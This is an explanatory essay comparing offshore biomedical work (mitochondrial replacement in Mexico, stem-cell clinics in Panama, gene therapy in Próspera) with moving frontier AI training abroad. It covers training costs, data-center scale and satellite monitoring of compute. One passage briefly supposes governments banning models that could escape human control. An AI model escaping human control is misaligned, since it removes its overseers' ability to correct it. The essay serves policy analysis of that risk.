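# Whether frontier AI training could move to permissive countries as banned biomedicine did

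## How did banned biomedical work move abroad, and why might AI training follow?

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a place with weaker rules in order to keep doing it. Shipowners do this when they register vessels in Panama or Liberia. In medicine, it usually happens when one country bans a procedure, or makes approval slow and expensive, and a doctor or patient then goes to a permissive state, one that allows the activity or does not regulate it.

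If some governments put strict rules on training the most capable AI models, that training might move abroad, as banned biomedical work did more than once. How far the medical precedent applies to AI depends largely on how much the doctors and companies had to take with them.

### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria, the structures that produce a cell's energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits only from the mother. If that DNA is faulty, the child may become gravely ill. Mitochondrial replacement is a way to avoid this. In one version, an embryologist moves the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose own chromosomes have been removed, then fertilizes the result. The United Kingdom legalized the technique, under license, in 2015. In the United States, Congress has used a clause in a spending bill since December 2015 to forbid the Food and Drug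 Administration (FDA) from spending money on accepting applications for trials with heritably modified embryos. The clause acts as a ban because no such trial can lawfully begin without an application to the FDA.

John Zhang ran the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, which also had branches in Mexico. A Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease, sought his help, and the woman gave birth to a boy in April 2016. Press reports that September said the mitochondrial replacement procedure was done in Mexico and quoted Zhang as saying that there were no rules there. In *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) relied on that account and concluded that the team had broken Mexican federal regulations, which allow research on assisted reproduction only to treat infertility.

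Zhang's team then published its own paper, which changed the account of where the work was done. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano noted in a correction that the team had done the egg work in New York, frozen the embryo and shipped it to the Guadalajara branch, where staff thawed it and transferred it to the patient. The patient went back to New York for the birth, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a legal survey of new reproductive techniques.

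Only one frozen embryo and one patient had to cross the border. The team started with five eggs. Four developed far enough for transfer, and one of those had a normal number of chromosomes. *Live Birth Derived From Oocyte Spindle Transfer To Prevent Mitochondrial Disease* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) includes images of the equipment in use, with one pipette holding the egg still while another sucks out the chromosomes.

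Neither country's law covered the whole procedure. Mexico's rules could not reach the egg work done in New York. The FDA's rules could, and in August 2017 the agency wrote to Zhang that such human research could not legally take place in the United States and that the embryo's export had met none of the available exemptions (FDA, 2017). The agency asked how Zhang would prevent a repeat. It named no specific penalty, and *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* records no further action.

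Zhang had done similar work abroad before. In 2003 a team that included Zhang reported a pregnancy in China from a related technique, and the Chinese health ministry responded by prohibiting the technique. After 2017 Zhang's company joined a clinic in Kyiv that charged about $8,000 to Ukrainian patients and $15,000 to foreigners. At least nine children had been born through the clinic's work by the time of the survey. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group opposed to heritable gene editing, the company also planned to sell the method for $100,000 as an infertility treatment to women aged 42 to 47. The Spanish firm Embryotools went abroad for a slightly different reason. Approval was more demanding in Spain, so the firm supported a trial with 25 participants in Athens and suggested that it would take the results back to the Spanish authorities.

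### Stem cells and the Próspera zone

Transplants of blood-forming stem cells are standard medicine for blood diseases. But many clinics sell injections of other stem cells for autism, spinal injury, multiple sclerosis or old age, with no robust evidence that they work. For *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama* (2026), Solis, Quintana and colleagues searched the web in October 2025 and found six such businesses in Panama, where earlier surveys had found one. Prices ran from $5,000 to $50,000. All six sold travel packages with extras such as flights, hotels and local tours. The oldest had previously operated in India, Mexico and Costa Rica.

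Panama is permissive in practice, though not in law. A 2018 decree restricts stem-cell treatment to licensed centers and approved trials, and the national bioethics committee has repeatedly reported the clinics' advertisements to the health ministry. According to Solis and colleagues, the ministry did not address those reports.

The work does not always need to move abroad, because a seller can stay where enforcement at home is weak. Chavez, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Online marketing practices of regenerative medicine clinics in US-Mexico border region*, counted 76 clinics in Tijuana in 2019 but also found many in San Diego. Among clinics that posted a price, a session averaged about $3,700 in Tijuana and $1,500 in San Diego, so patients were not obviously crossing the border for lower prices, though the two cities' clinics did not offer the same mix of treatments. Turner, Martinez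 and colleagues (2023), in *Businesses marketing purported stem cell treatments and exosome therapies for COVID-19*, mapped 60 clinics selling cell products against COVID-19, of which 24 were in the United States and 22 in Mexico.

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is a privately managed special economic zone with its own business regulations, which its managers advertise to drug developers. Minicircle, a company from Austin, Texas, set up a clinical site there in 2021. It sells a gene therapy that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that affects muscle growth. *Bryan Johnson is being used as a human guinea pig* (Royle, 2023) gives the price as $25,000 and describes a trial in which Minicircle injected 44 people and followed them for three months. Johnson, a wealthy American who experiments on his own ageing, flew in for the treatment and paid nothing because the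 publicity was worth more to the company than the fee. The procedure is a single injection into body fat that takes about 30 seconds, according to Entrepreneur's *This Gene Therapy Startup Wants to Change the Way We Age*.

A second company, Unlimited Bio, was selling a gene therapy in the zone within six months of incorporating there. Its chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, told Pharmaceutical Technology that most of its patients come from outside Honduras. Minicircle no longer depends on one host country. *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* (Flook, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the company was taking names for another therapy that customers could get in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama.

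### Embryo editing

The last case involves a company that was still looking for a site abroad. Several American startups want to edit the genes of human embryos to prevent inherited disease, which the same congressional clause blocks. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that one of them, Preventive, had backing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and was working toward a birth. Long later said on KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions, "possibly the United Arab Emirates", where Long said embryo editing is legal. The reporters could not establish how the arrangement would work or where the customers would live. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, denied having found a couple to take part and said there would be no pregnancy until research showed the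 method was safe.

The report about the Emirates is therefore evidence only that Preventive was comparing countries. At that point, the company had only incorporated at a shared office in San Francisco and expressed hope, on Harrington's blog, that editing might one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle.

Its rivals made little progress. Bloomberg had reported that Bootstrap Bio might begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. The company closed in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a conflict between founders, Undark (2026) reported. Tie started another firm, Origin Genomics, which was testing its technology on cells in New York City, according to Stein (2026) in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing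 embryos is safe*. Money problems and a conflict between founders stopped two of these companies before any regulator did, so a banned project can need more than a permissive state.

### What made moving easy

Five conditions recur across these cases. The first is that the law applied only within a country's borders. The FDA could object to Zhang because the egg work happened in Manhattan. It would have had much weaker grounds if the team had done all of that work in Guadalajara. Similarly, American rules on selling gene therapies did not stop an American from flying to Roatán to get one.

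Fixed costs were also low. What a clinic charges roughly limits what it can spend, and one that charges $8,000 to $15,000 and produces a handful of births is not paying off a large plant. Zhang did not have to build anything in Mexico because the branch already existed.

Mitochondrial replacement relies on fine pipettes, freezers and incubators that fertility clinics everywhere use, so no government could cut off these tools without also cutting off ordinary fertility treatment.

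Patients and doctors moved easily too. The Jordanian patient went to Guadalajara, the stem-cell patients fly to Panama, and Zhang took a rare skill from one country to the next.

Finally, outsiders could see very little. The first news of the 2016 birth came nearly six months later. The Greek authorities approved the Athens trial without the public knowing. In China, the scientist He Jiankui edited embryos that became twin girls, and a journalist broke the story in November 2018, after their birth. A Chinese court later sent He to prison, too late to prevent the births.

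Treatments tested abroad have not easily gained acceptance at home. Morgunov does not believe that the FDA or its European counterpart would approve a therapy based on data from Próspera. A company there can treat visitors, but it cannot easily turn the results into a product for American pharmacies. This helps explain why the offshore trade has stayed small, with trials of 25 or 44 people.

### What a frontier training run is

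A modern AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large mathematical function. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called model weights, and it has billions of them or many more. The weights start out random. In the first and longest stage of training, a computer feeds the model some text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages give the model tasks, such as writing a working program, and adjust the weights toward the attempts that succeeded. The result is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy and run elsewhere.

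Inference is running a trained model to answer queries or do tasks. Training and inference both use computing capacity, or compute. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the huge numbers of multiplications that such models require. Analysts often state the size of a data center in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022, that would give the same capacity.

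A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. The standard rises every year, so a run that counted as frontier in 2023 would not count now. Such a run uses many thousands of chips, constantly exchanging data, for weeks or months in one or more data centers. A data center's host state is the country where it is located.

A trained AI model is at least as portable as a frozen embryo, but training one takes far more equipment than medical work done with two pipettes.

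### The argument by analogy

The argument that AI would follow medicine is seldom spelled out in full. It needs something like these steps:

1. Some states will restrict frontier training and at least one capable state will not.
2. The restriction will apply to training on the restricting state's own territory and not to the same training elsewhere.
3. A developer can get everything the work needs in the permissive state, including chips, electricity and skilled staff.
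4. The developer gains more by carrying on there than it loses by moving.
5. The strict states cannot detect and stop the work in time, or keep its product from being useful.
6. In medicine, where these conditions held, banned work moved.
7. So frontier training would move as well.

The biomedical record supports step 6 but none of the steps before it. It shows what happened under certain conditions, but the analogy also requires evidence that those conditions hold for AI training. Step 1 is easy to believe. Step 2 depends on how legislators write the law, since some laws still apply to a country's companies and citizens when they operate abroad. A clinic and a training run seem to differ most on steps 3 and 5.

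Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, is among those who expect the move. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) takes finance as its model, where a trust in one country owns a shell company in a second, which owns a yacht in a third, and no single authority can follow the chain. Nussbaum imagines an AI business built the same way, with a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm licensed from Ireland, training data from a country with weak privacy rules, a leased data center in Brazil and the profits in Guernsey. The scenario is plausible, but it concerns a firm that wants a text generator without safeguards to produce election misinformation. Even if the firm does some training in Brazil, it does not need one of the most capable models of its time. The scenario therefore does not show step 3, that a developer could assemble what a frontier run needs in a permissive state.

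Nussbaum's shipping example supports the case more strongly. Ships are massive and easy to track, yet their owners can choose lax regulators by registering them in Panama or Liberia, so size and visibility alone do not prevent regulatory arbitrage. But a shipowner can change a ship's flag while keeping the ship where the trade is. This works because the rules in question depend on registration, and it would fail against a rule that applied to the engine room regardless of the ship's flag.

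Tshilidzi Marwala makes a more cautious forecast in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by the United Nations University in March 2026. Marwala writes that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one jurisdiction might move development to one with fewer restrictions, much as merchants once docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. If one country requires strict stress tests of advanced models and another does not, skipping the tests becomes a competitive advantage. This argument is relevant to step 4. Neither Marwala nor Nussbaum gives an example of a training run that moved.

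The reasons for doubt are mostly about hardware. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large concentrations of it are detectable, suppliers can deny it to particular users, officials can count it, and very few companies make the chips. If they are right, governments have a means of controlling AI training that they never had for mitochondrial replacement, which casts doubt on steps 3 and 5.

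Nussbaum conceded in 2023 that the most effective systems were large and expensive and belonged to firms with much to lose from irresponsible behavior, but argued that models would get smaller and spread to less constrained organizations. That may well be true of models at any given level of ability. Frontier models won't necessarily get smaller, though, because a developer that learns to do more with less compute can also use the compute it saves to train a more capable model.

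### Why one willing host could be enough

Most rules still work when some people evade them. The clinic in Kyiv helped a few families, but the American ban continued to apply to everyone who did not travel. Much of the risk fell on the people who chose to go and on their children. The ban largely worked if its purpose was to keep an unproven procedure out of American medicine.

A rule on frontier training might have a different purpose. Suppose governments forbid a certain kind of model because they think it could help someone cause a catastrophe or could itself escape human control. They want nobody to build it, so a single completed training run anywhere defeats the rule's purpose. The developer can then copy the model at almost no cost and sell access to it over the internet to customers in the countries that kept the rule. A single permissive country does less damage to a milder rule,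 such as one that requires safety tests before release, because the strict countries can still refuse the untested product in their own markets.

The more countries that can host a training run, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse. Suppose each capable country has a 95% chance of refusing and decides independently. The chance that all refuse is about 77% with 5 countries, 36% with 20, and 8% with 50. In practice, unanimous refusal is more likely than in this example, because governments imitate one another and a powerful state can press all of them at once. But the last country willing to host can charge the most, which gives governments a financial reason to accept, just as small states earn a good deal from registering foreign-owned ships.

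Nearly any country with a good fertility laboratory can host a fertility procedure, but a frontier training run requires a country where a developer can assemble the chips, electricity and permission. A coalition that wants its rule to hold can therefore try to limit how many countries could host a run, as well as influence whether those countries are willing to host one.

### What exactly could move

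AI "going offshore" could mean several things, and a rule that stops one may not stop the others.

In the most literal version, a developer builds a data center in a permissive state, or rents space in an existing one, and trains the model there. This is the counterpart of doing the egg work in Guadalajara. It is also the version most exposed to hardware controls. Many shipments of advanced AI chips require an export license, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer. Governments can add end-use controls, which depend on what an item will be used for, or for whom, and not only on its destination.

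A company can instead move its legal seat, which takes lawyers and a registered address but doesn't require moving any chips. This helps it avoid rules that apply to companies incorporated in a certain country, much as registering a ship in Liberia helps its owner avoid another country's rules. It doesn't help the company avoid a rule on what happens inside a data center in Texas.

AI researchers and hardware can move abroad together or separately. Zhang's career shows how much expertise a few people can take with them, and frontier AI also depends on a fairly small number of researchers. But AI researchers, unlike embryologists, can work remotely. Engineers in San Francisco can direct a training run in another hemisphere, so a developer could train abroad without asking anyone to emigrate. It could also lose its researchers to a foreign rival while its hardware stays at home.

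The weights are the easiest part to move. A developer could train at home, where the chips are, and send the file to a country with looser rules on use. It could also train abroad and bring the file back. The frozen embryo took the first route, and the FDA's letter shows that the agency considered the shipment itself a breach. But the agency learned what had been shipped from Zhang's published article, and a file is even harder for an inspector to find than a frozen embryo.

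The least noticeable way for work to move abroad is for a company to keep its existing operations in place and make only its next investment elsewhere. Embryotools chose Athens for its trial from the start, rather than moving a trial there from Spain. An AI developer facing a new rule might likewise keep all its current sites running and build its next large data center in another country. It would be hard to prove that the rule caused this choice, because companies also choose sites for cheap electricity, quick permits and subsidies, and countries with loose rules will often offer those too.

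## How does a frontier training run compare with a clinic in cost, size and visibility?

Training a model abroad requires computing time for the run and a data center to supply it. The data center costs at least ten times as much as the computing time, but a developer that rents its chips pays only for the computing time.

### What one run costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 246 million H100-hours (one H100 chip running for one hour). That much computing would cost $490 million at rental prices of around $2 an hour. The run also used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) equates this with all the energy that a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. These figures are rough because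 xAI's public statements about the run are vague.

Grok 4 is no longer a frontier model, and the cost of a current run is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate gives nearly $3 billion by December 2026. Yet Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the most expensive known run up to July 2026, still puts it in the hundreds of millions. Either costs have grown more slowly than the trend, or nobody outside the companies can yet estimate the newest runs. The public evidence probably doesn't support a narrower range than $500 million to $3 billion.

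The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23% and 12% of their research compute budgets on final runs.

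If a rule covers only the run that produces the finished model, a developer can keep its experiments at home and do only that run abroad, as Zhang's team did only the embryo transfer in Guadalajara. Only part of the developer's total budget would then have to be spent abroad. To avoid a rule that also covered large experiments, a developer would have to move much more of its work.

Research staff are also a large cost, accounting for 29–49% of development cost in Epoch AI's 2024 study of leading models, compared with 47–67% for hardware and 2–6% for energy. Researchers don't need to move to the host country, but the electricians who wire the building and the technicians who replace failed parts have to be there. A host state can bring in these workers from abroad, as the Gulf states have long done for other construction.

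### What the site costs

Stargate UAE, a data center under construction in Abu Dhabi, shows the scale of the second bill. OpenAI is due to use it, and the chips will probably belong to G42, an Emirati technology company. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry last updated on November 18, 2026, lists no capacity in operation. It projects 200 megawatts for December 1, 2026, supporting about 253,000 H100-equivalents at a cost of $7.6 billion. For the full site, in early 2028, it projects 1,000 megawatts (one gigawatt), about 2 million H100-equivalents and a cost of $37.9 billion. One gigawatt would supply somewhat under a million American homes. The newest satellite image behind the projected dates is a year old.

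Dividing cost by power gives $38 million per megawatt for the first phase and $37.9 million for the whole. The figures nearly match because Epoch AI, according to its *Methodology*, multiplies every site's power by the same $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. Power here means what the computing equipment draws, without cooling. Real costs vary with chip prices, local wages and tax breaks, so the figure for Abu Dhabi is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

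Computing capacity per megawatt rises from about 1,270 H100-equivalents in the first phase to about 2,020 across the finished site, because later buildings should hold more efficient chips. In the first phase, one H100-equivalent and its share of the building cost about $30,000, the price of two procedures for foreigners at the Kyiv clinic.

How much larger a training run is than a clinic therefore depends on what one compares:

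- One run against one procedure: $490 million is about 33,000 times the $15,000 that the Kyiv clinic charged a foreigner, and about 20,000 times the $25,000 price of Minicircle's injection.
- One megawatt against one procedure: $38 million would pay for about 2,500 procedures in Kyiv.
- The first phase in Abu Dhabi against a whole clinical trial: Minicircle injected 44 people, who would have brought in $1.1 million if all had paid full price. The $7.6 billion site costs about 6,900 times as much.
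- The same site against one procedure: about 500,000 times as much.

Comparing the site with the trial is probably the fairest way to account for fixed costs, since a clinic pays for its premises out of its revenue. The comparison is still rough, because the total charged to those 44 people is unknown. On any of these measures, the gap is at least a factor of 1,000.

A gap that size limits who can move but does not by itself prevent a move. An AI developer can also earn far more than a clinic, because OpenAI serves around a billion people with the same few models, while the Kyiv clinic sold each procedure once, to a patient who had to come to Kyiv.

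Time may be a more serious obstacle than money. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. Smaller sites can open faster, and Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. But according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a developer that responded to a new rule by starting to build a site as powerful as today's largest would have less than a fifth of the record power when the site opened. A developer could avoid the delay by renting space in a finished building, so existing capacity in permissive states matters more than what they could build.

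### Why the chips must work together

Training Grok 4 would take about 28,000 years on a single H100 and a little over three months on 100,000 of them. The developer therefore has to divide the work across many chips, which is awkward because every adjustment to the weights depends on the previous one.

In outline, the developer arranges the chips in groups and gives each group a different batch of text. The model is too large for one chip's memory, so each chip in a group holds part of it and passes intermediate results to the others. Each group calculates how the model's weights should change to reduce errors on its batch. The groups then combine their results so that all of them start the next step with identical weights. These steps repeat for weeks, and one slow chip or cable can hold up thousands of others. Operators therefore pack the chips into dense racks to keep the connections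 short and fast, and these racks need heavy cooling.

A developer can use fewer chips and train for longer, up to a point. If the first phase in Abu Dhabi ran at its projected capacity and used its chips as efficiently as xAI did, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 40 days. But Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, which implies a run roughly ten times as large by late 2026. That run would occupy the first phase for over a year, by which time the model would be well behind its competitors. The full site could complete it in about seven weeks, although by 2028 the same trend would have made frontier runs larger still.

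Developers usually train a frontier model on one campus for convenience, but that may change. Epoch AI suggests that they may spread training over more clusters once they can no longer make runs longer. Ostrovsky cites electricity as a reason to spread it out, since a frontier run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade and the largest power plant in the United States generates about 7. Companies could then link several data centers by fiber-optic cable, and a single run could use hardware in a strict country and a permissive one at the same time.

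Distance from users matters much less than distance between chips. During training, no customer is waiting for an answer. The developer sends the training data to the site once and gets back a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Even in inference, where a person does wait, a signal between Abu Dhabi and California adds only a fraction of a second. A user in San Francisco can use a model from Abu Dhabi without knowing where the developer trained it.

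### How outsiders find and measure a data center

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with a lead from the news, a company announcement or a local planning file. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for a large patch of freshly cleared land, found the buildings on it and matched their shape to buildings at a known Amazon site in Indiana. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show clearing and new roofs. For finer detail, the group buys commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

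An AI data center can be distinguished from a warehouse by the combination of cooling machinery on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and power. Epoch AI points out that permits provide less evidence in countries where local authorities publish less.

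An analyst can estimate a data center's power use from a picture of its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity entering the data center leaves it as heat. The analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures their fans. A formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products then gives how much heat the units can remove, and the analyst uses this to estimate how much power the computers draw. Dividing that power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips, if the analyst knows or can guess which chips are inside.

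Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a check on this method. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from those dimensions. A permit lists the water flow of the same equipment as 144,480 gallons a minute, which by standard conversions is about 212 megawatts, within 1% of Epoch AI's figure.

Omaha was a favorable case. The group's analysis suggests that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so when it estimates 200 megawatts, the true figure is probably between about 140 and 280. Larger errors happen when an analyst misreads the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They found the mistake because that figure was implausible for a building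 of that size. Reading the images still depends partly on experience. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze them.

The method also works in a country that does not cooperate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Epoch AI judged that a building was operating when satellite images showed cars parked in front and the colored smears that spinning fan blades leave over cooling units. By August 2026 it estimated the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Abu Dhabi's first phase would need only slightly more power for three times the computing capacity, because it would use better chips. An outsider who measures a site's power correctly can therefore still badly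 misjudge its computing capacity if they are wrong about which chips it uses.

Some sites escape notice altogether. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Sites below 100 megawatts attract little press. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Governments can presumably find more sites, since they have their own satellites and can demand records within their own territory.

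A photograph of a data center's roof cannot show which model is being trained inside. The cooling fans run whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions with an old one. Training tends to need high, steady power, so electricity meter readings might give a hint, but many sites do both kinds of work. Outsiders often do not know who the tenant is. These limits on what outsiders can see are a serious problem for a regulator with a rule about training runs. The FDA faced a similar problem with Zhang, because finding the clinic was far easier than finding out what was done there.

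### Who has the compute

Few companies use enough compute to train at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
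| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and SpaceX now rents some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google. A government therefore cannot tell who is training what by watching the owners of data centers, and a developer could move a run by signing a lease elsewhere.

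All five developers are American, and so are most of the sites in Epoch AI's database, partly because Epoch began with American sites and finds their records easier to get. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, against 81,000 at Horinger. This concentration makes control easier, because most of the frontier is on one government's soil. But it could change quickly. If Stargate UAE reaches its full projected size, it will have more capacity than Colossus 2 has today, although larger American sites should exist by then.

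Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply of compute at the end of 2025. On these figures, other users had several million H100-equivalents, more than twenty times the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Much of that compute is scattered, busy with other work or in places where a developer could not lease it, so the total is weak evidence of how many sites could host a frontier run.

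Few AI developers could pay for a frontier training run, though the largest can afford one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough for twenty runs at the cost of Grok 4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as showing $131 billion on hand, enough for three gigawatt-scale sites. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. By contrast, MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed yearly research compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million, each less than half the cost of the Grok 4 run. Plenty of governments and large corporations could find $500 million for a single run, but they would also need the experiments and people to make it succeed.

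Small operators made most of the moves abroad in biomedicine, but they can't afford a frontier training run. The companies that can afford one also have the money to train abroad, but they have more to lose at home than a fertility clinic does, including compute contracts that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion for Anthropic.

### Can something so large and visible still move?

The two activities differ on nearly every point that made moving easy for doctors:

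| | Offshore clinic | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one procedure or run | $8,000–15,000 in Kyiv; $25,000 for Minicircle's injection | About $490 million for Grok 4; perhaps up to $3 billion now |
| Premises | A branch that already existed, in Zhang's case | $7.6 billion for 200 megawatts, or rent in an existing site |
| Time to open | Under six months for Unlimited Bio | Four months at the fastest; about two years for a gigawatt |
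| Who must travel | The patient, and sometimes the doctor | Builders and technicians, but neither researchers nor users |
| First sign to outsiders | News reports nearly six months after the 2016 birth | Cleared land about 18 months before the planned opening in Abu Dhabi |
| What outsiders cannot see | Usually the whole procedure | Which model is in training, and often whose it is |

The features listed in the right-hand column can keep frontier training from moving only if some government is willing and able to act on what it sees.

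Panama's health ministry received repeated reports about the stem-cell clinics and did not address them. Similarly, a state that has invited a data center can learn the most about the site, through its permits and power grid, but has the least reason to object. Nobody has tried to hide Stargate UAE, and a developer that acts lawfully in the host state has no need to hide its data center.

Most governments that object will be outside the host country, and early warning helps them only if they can apply pressure. They might deny export licenses for the chips, threaten the developer's business at home, or bargain with the host. For a new site, satellite images give them a year or more to try. That is more warning than they had in medicine, where the first news came after the birth.

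Governments would have much less warning if the developer leased capacity in a data center that was already running. There would be no new construction to see, and the run could be over in two or three months. Even a government that had counted the cooling fans on the roof would need a tenant list, an informant or an inspector to learn that a forbidden run was under way.

Much of a data center can also be moved, despite its size. About two-thirds of its cost is servers and network equipment, according to Epoch AI's figures, and the owner could remove these and fly them to another country. This would be a last resort, because the owner would lose months and abandon buildings and power lines worth billions of dollars. But the main barrier to taking the equipment across a border is legal permission, not weight.

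## Do large, capital-heavy industries move to escape rules?

A company with billions of dollars invested in buildings and power lines has a reason to stay where it is. The history of AI is too short to show how strong that reason is, but factory owners, Bitcoin miners and shipowners also own expensive equipment and have all faced rules they could escape by going abroad.

### Polluting factories

The pollution haven hypothesis is that strict environmental law drives polluting production to countries with weaker law. Economists looked for this effect in trade data for years and mostly found little. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) tested whether averaging across industries had hidden a real effect in the industries that could move most easily.

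The economists used American data because no other country had recorded the cost of pollution control for long enough. The data cover 382 manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. For each industry and year, they compared the cost of running pollution controls, as a share of spending on materials, with net imports (imports minus exports), as a share of the industry's American shipments. If regulation pushes production abroad, an industry's net imports should rise when its pollution costs rise. The regression compares each industry with itself over time, removes changes that affected all industries in the same year, and adjusts for tariffs and the industry's use of skilled labor and capital.

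On average, a 1% increase in pollution costs went with a 0.04% increase in net imports, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the increase was about 0.2% and statistically significant.

The economists then let the effect vary with three obstacles to moving: the cost of shipping the product, the cost of the plant, and the benefit of being near other firms in the same industry. Plant cost mattered most. They measured it as the value of an industry's buildings and other structures divided by its annual shipments. With this obstacle alone in the regression, a one-point rise in the pollution-cost share raises net imports by the following number of percentage points:

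2.12 − 5.47 × plant cost

At the average plant cost of 0.237, the effect is 0.82. It shrinks to zero at a plant cost of about 0.39. Cement, flat glass and pulp have some of the highest plant costs, and book publishing and meat products have some of the lowest.

With all three obstacles in the regression, a 1% increase in pollution costs raises net imports by 0.32% in an industry that scores as mobile on every measure, but by only 0.04% in one that scores as immobile on every measure. (The article's text calls these changes decreases, but its coefficients show increases.)

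Large, capital-heavy industries tend not to move to escape rules, probably because a firm that leaves must abandon one plant and pay for another, while the savings from weaker rules build up slowly and may end if the new country tightens its own law. A firm with a cheap plant can move for even a temporary advantage. The most polluting industries were also among the least mobile, so the firms that would gain most from weaker rules tended to have the most invested where they were.

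A data center would rank among the less mobile industries on this measure. In Epoch AI's cost model, land, buildings and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt. If the finished Stargate UAE site rented out all its capacity at $2 per H100-hour, it would earn about $35 billion a year, which gives a plant cost of 0.34. The first phase, which has less efficient chips, would have a plant cost of 0.54. These figures are rough, and a formula fitted to factories of the 1980s may not hold for data centers. They also apply to the building's owner. A developer that rents its chips has almost no plant cost, so it may still be highly mobile.

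### Where the next factory goes

More recent research on carbon prices suggests that regulation affects new investment more than existing plants. In an emissions trading system, a government caps total emissions and requires firms to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of such systems. Economic models predicted that increases elsewhere would cancel about 27% of the emissions saved, on average. Studies of firms' actual behaviour found no significant effect on international trade in goods or on the shifting of emissions between a company's own sites.

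The effect on investment was significant, though only four studies measured it. Regulated firms made more of their new investments in places outside the permit system, and some of the studies found a stronger response in industries that were mobile or needed less capital. Firms responded this way even in China's pilot schemes, where a permit cost about $5 a tonne on average. *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) found a similar pattern among multinationals with operations in Africa. As carbon prices rose for their European operations, the companies invested less in Europe but no less worldwide, and their African subsidiaries emitted more.

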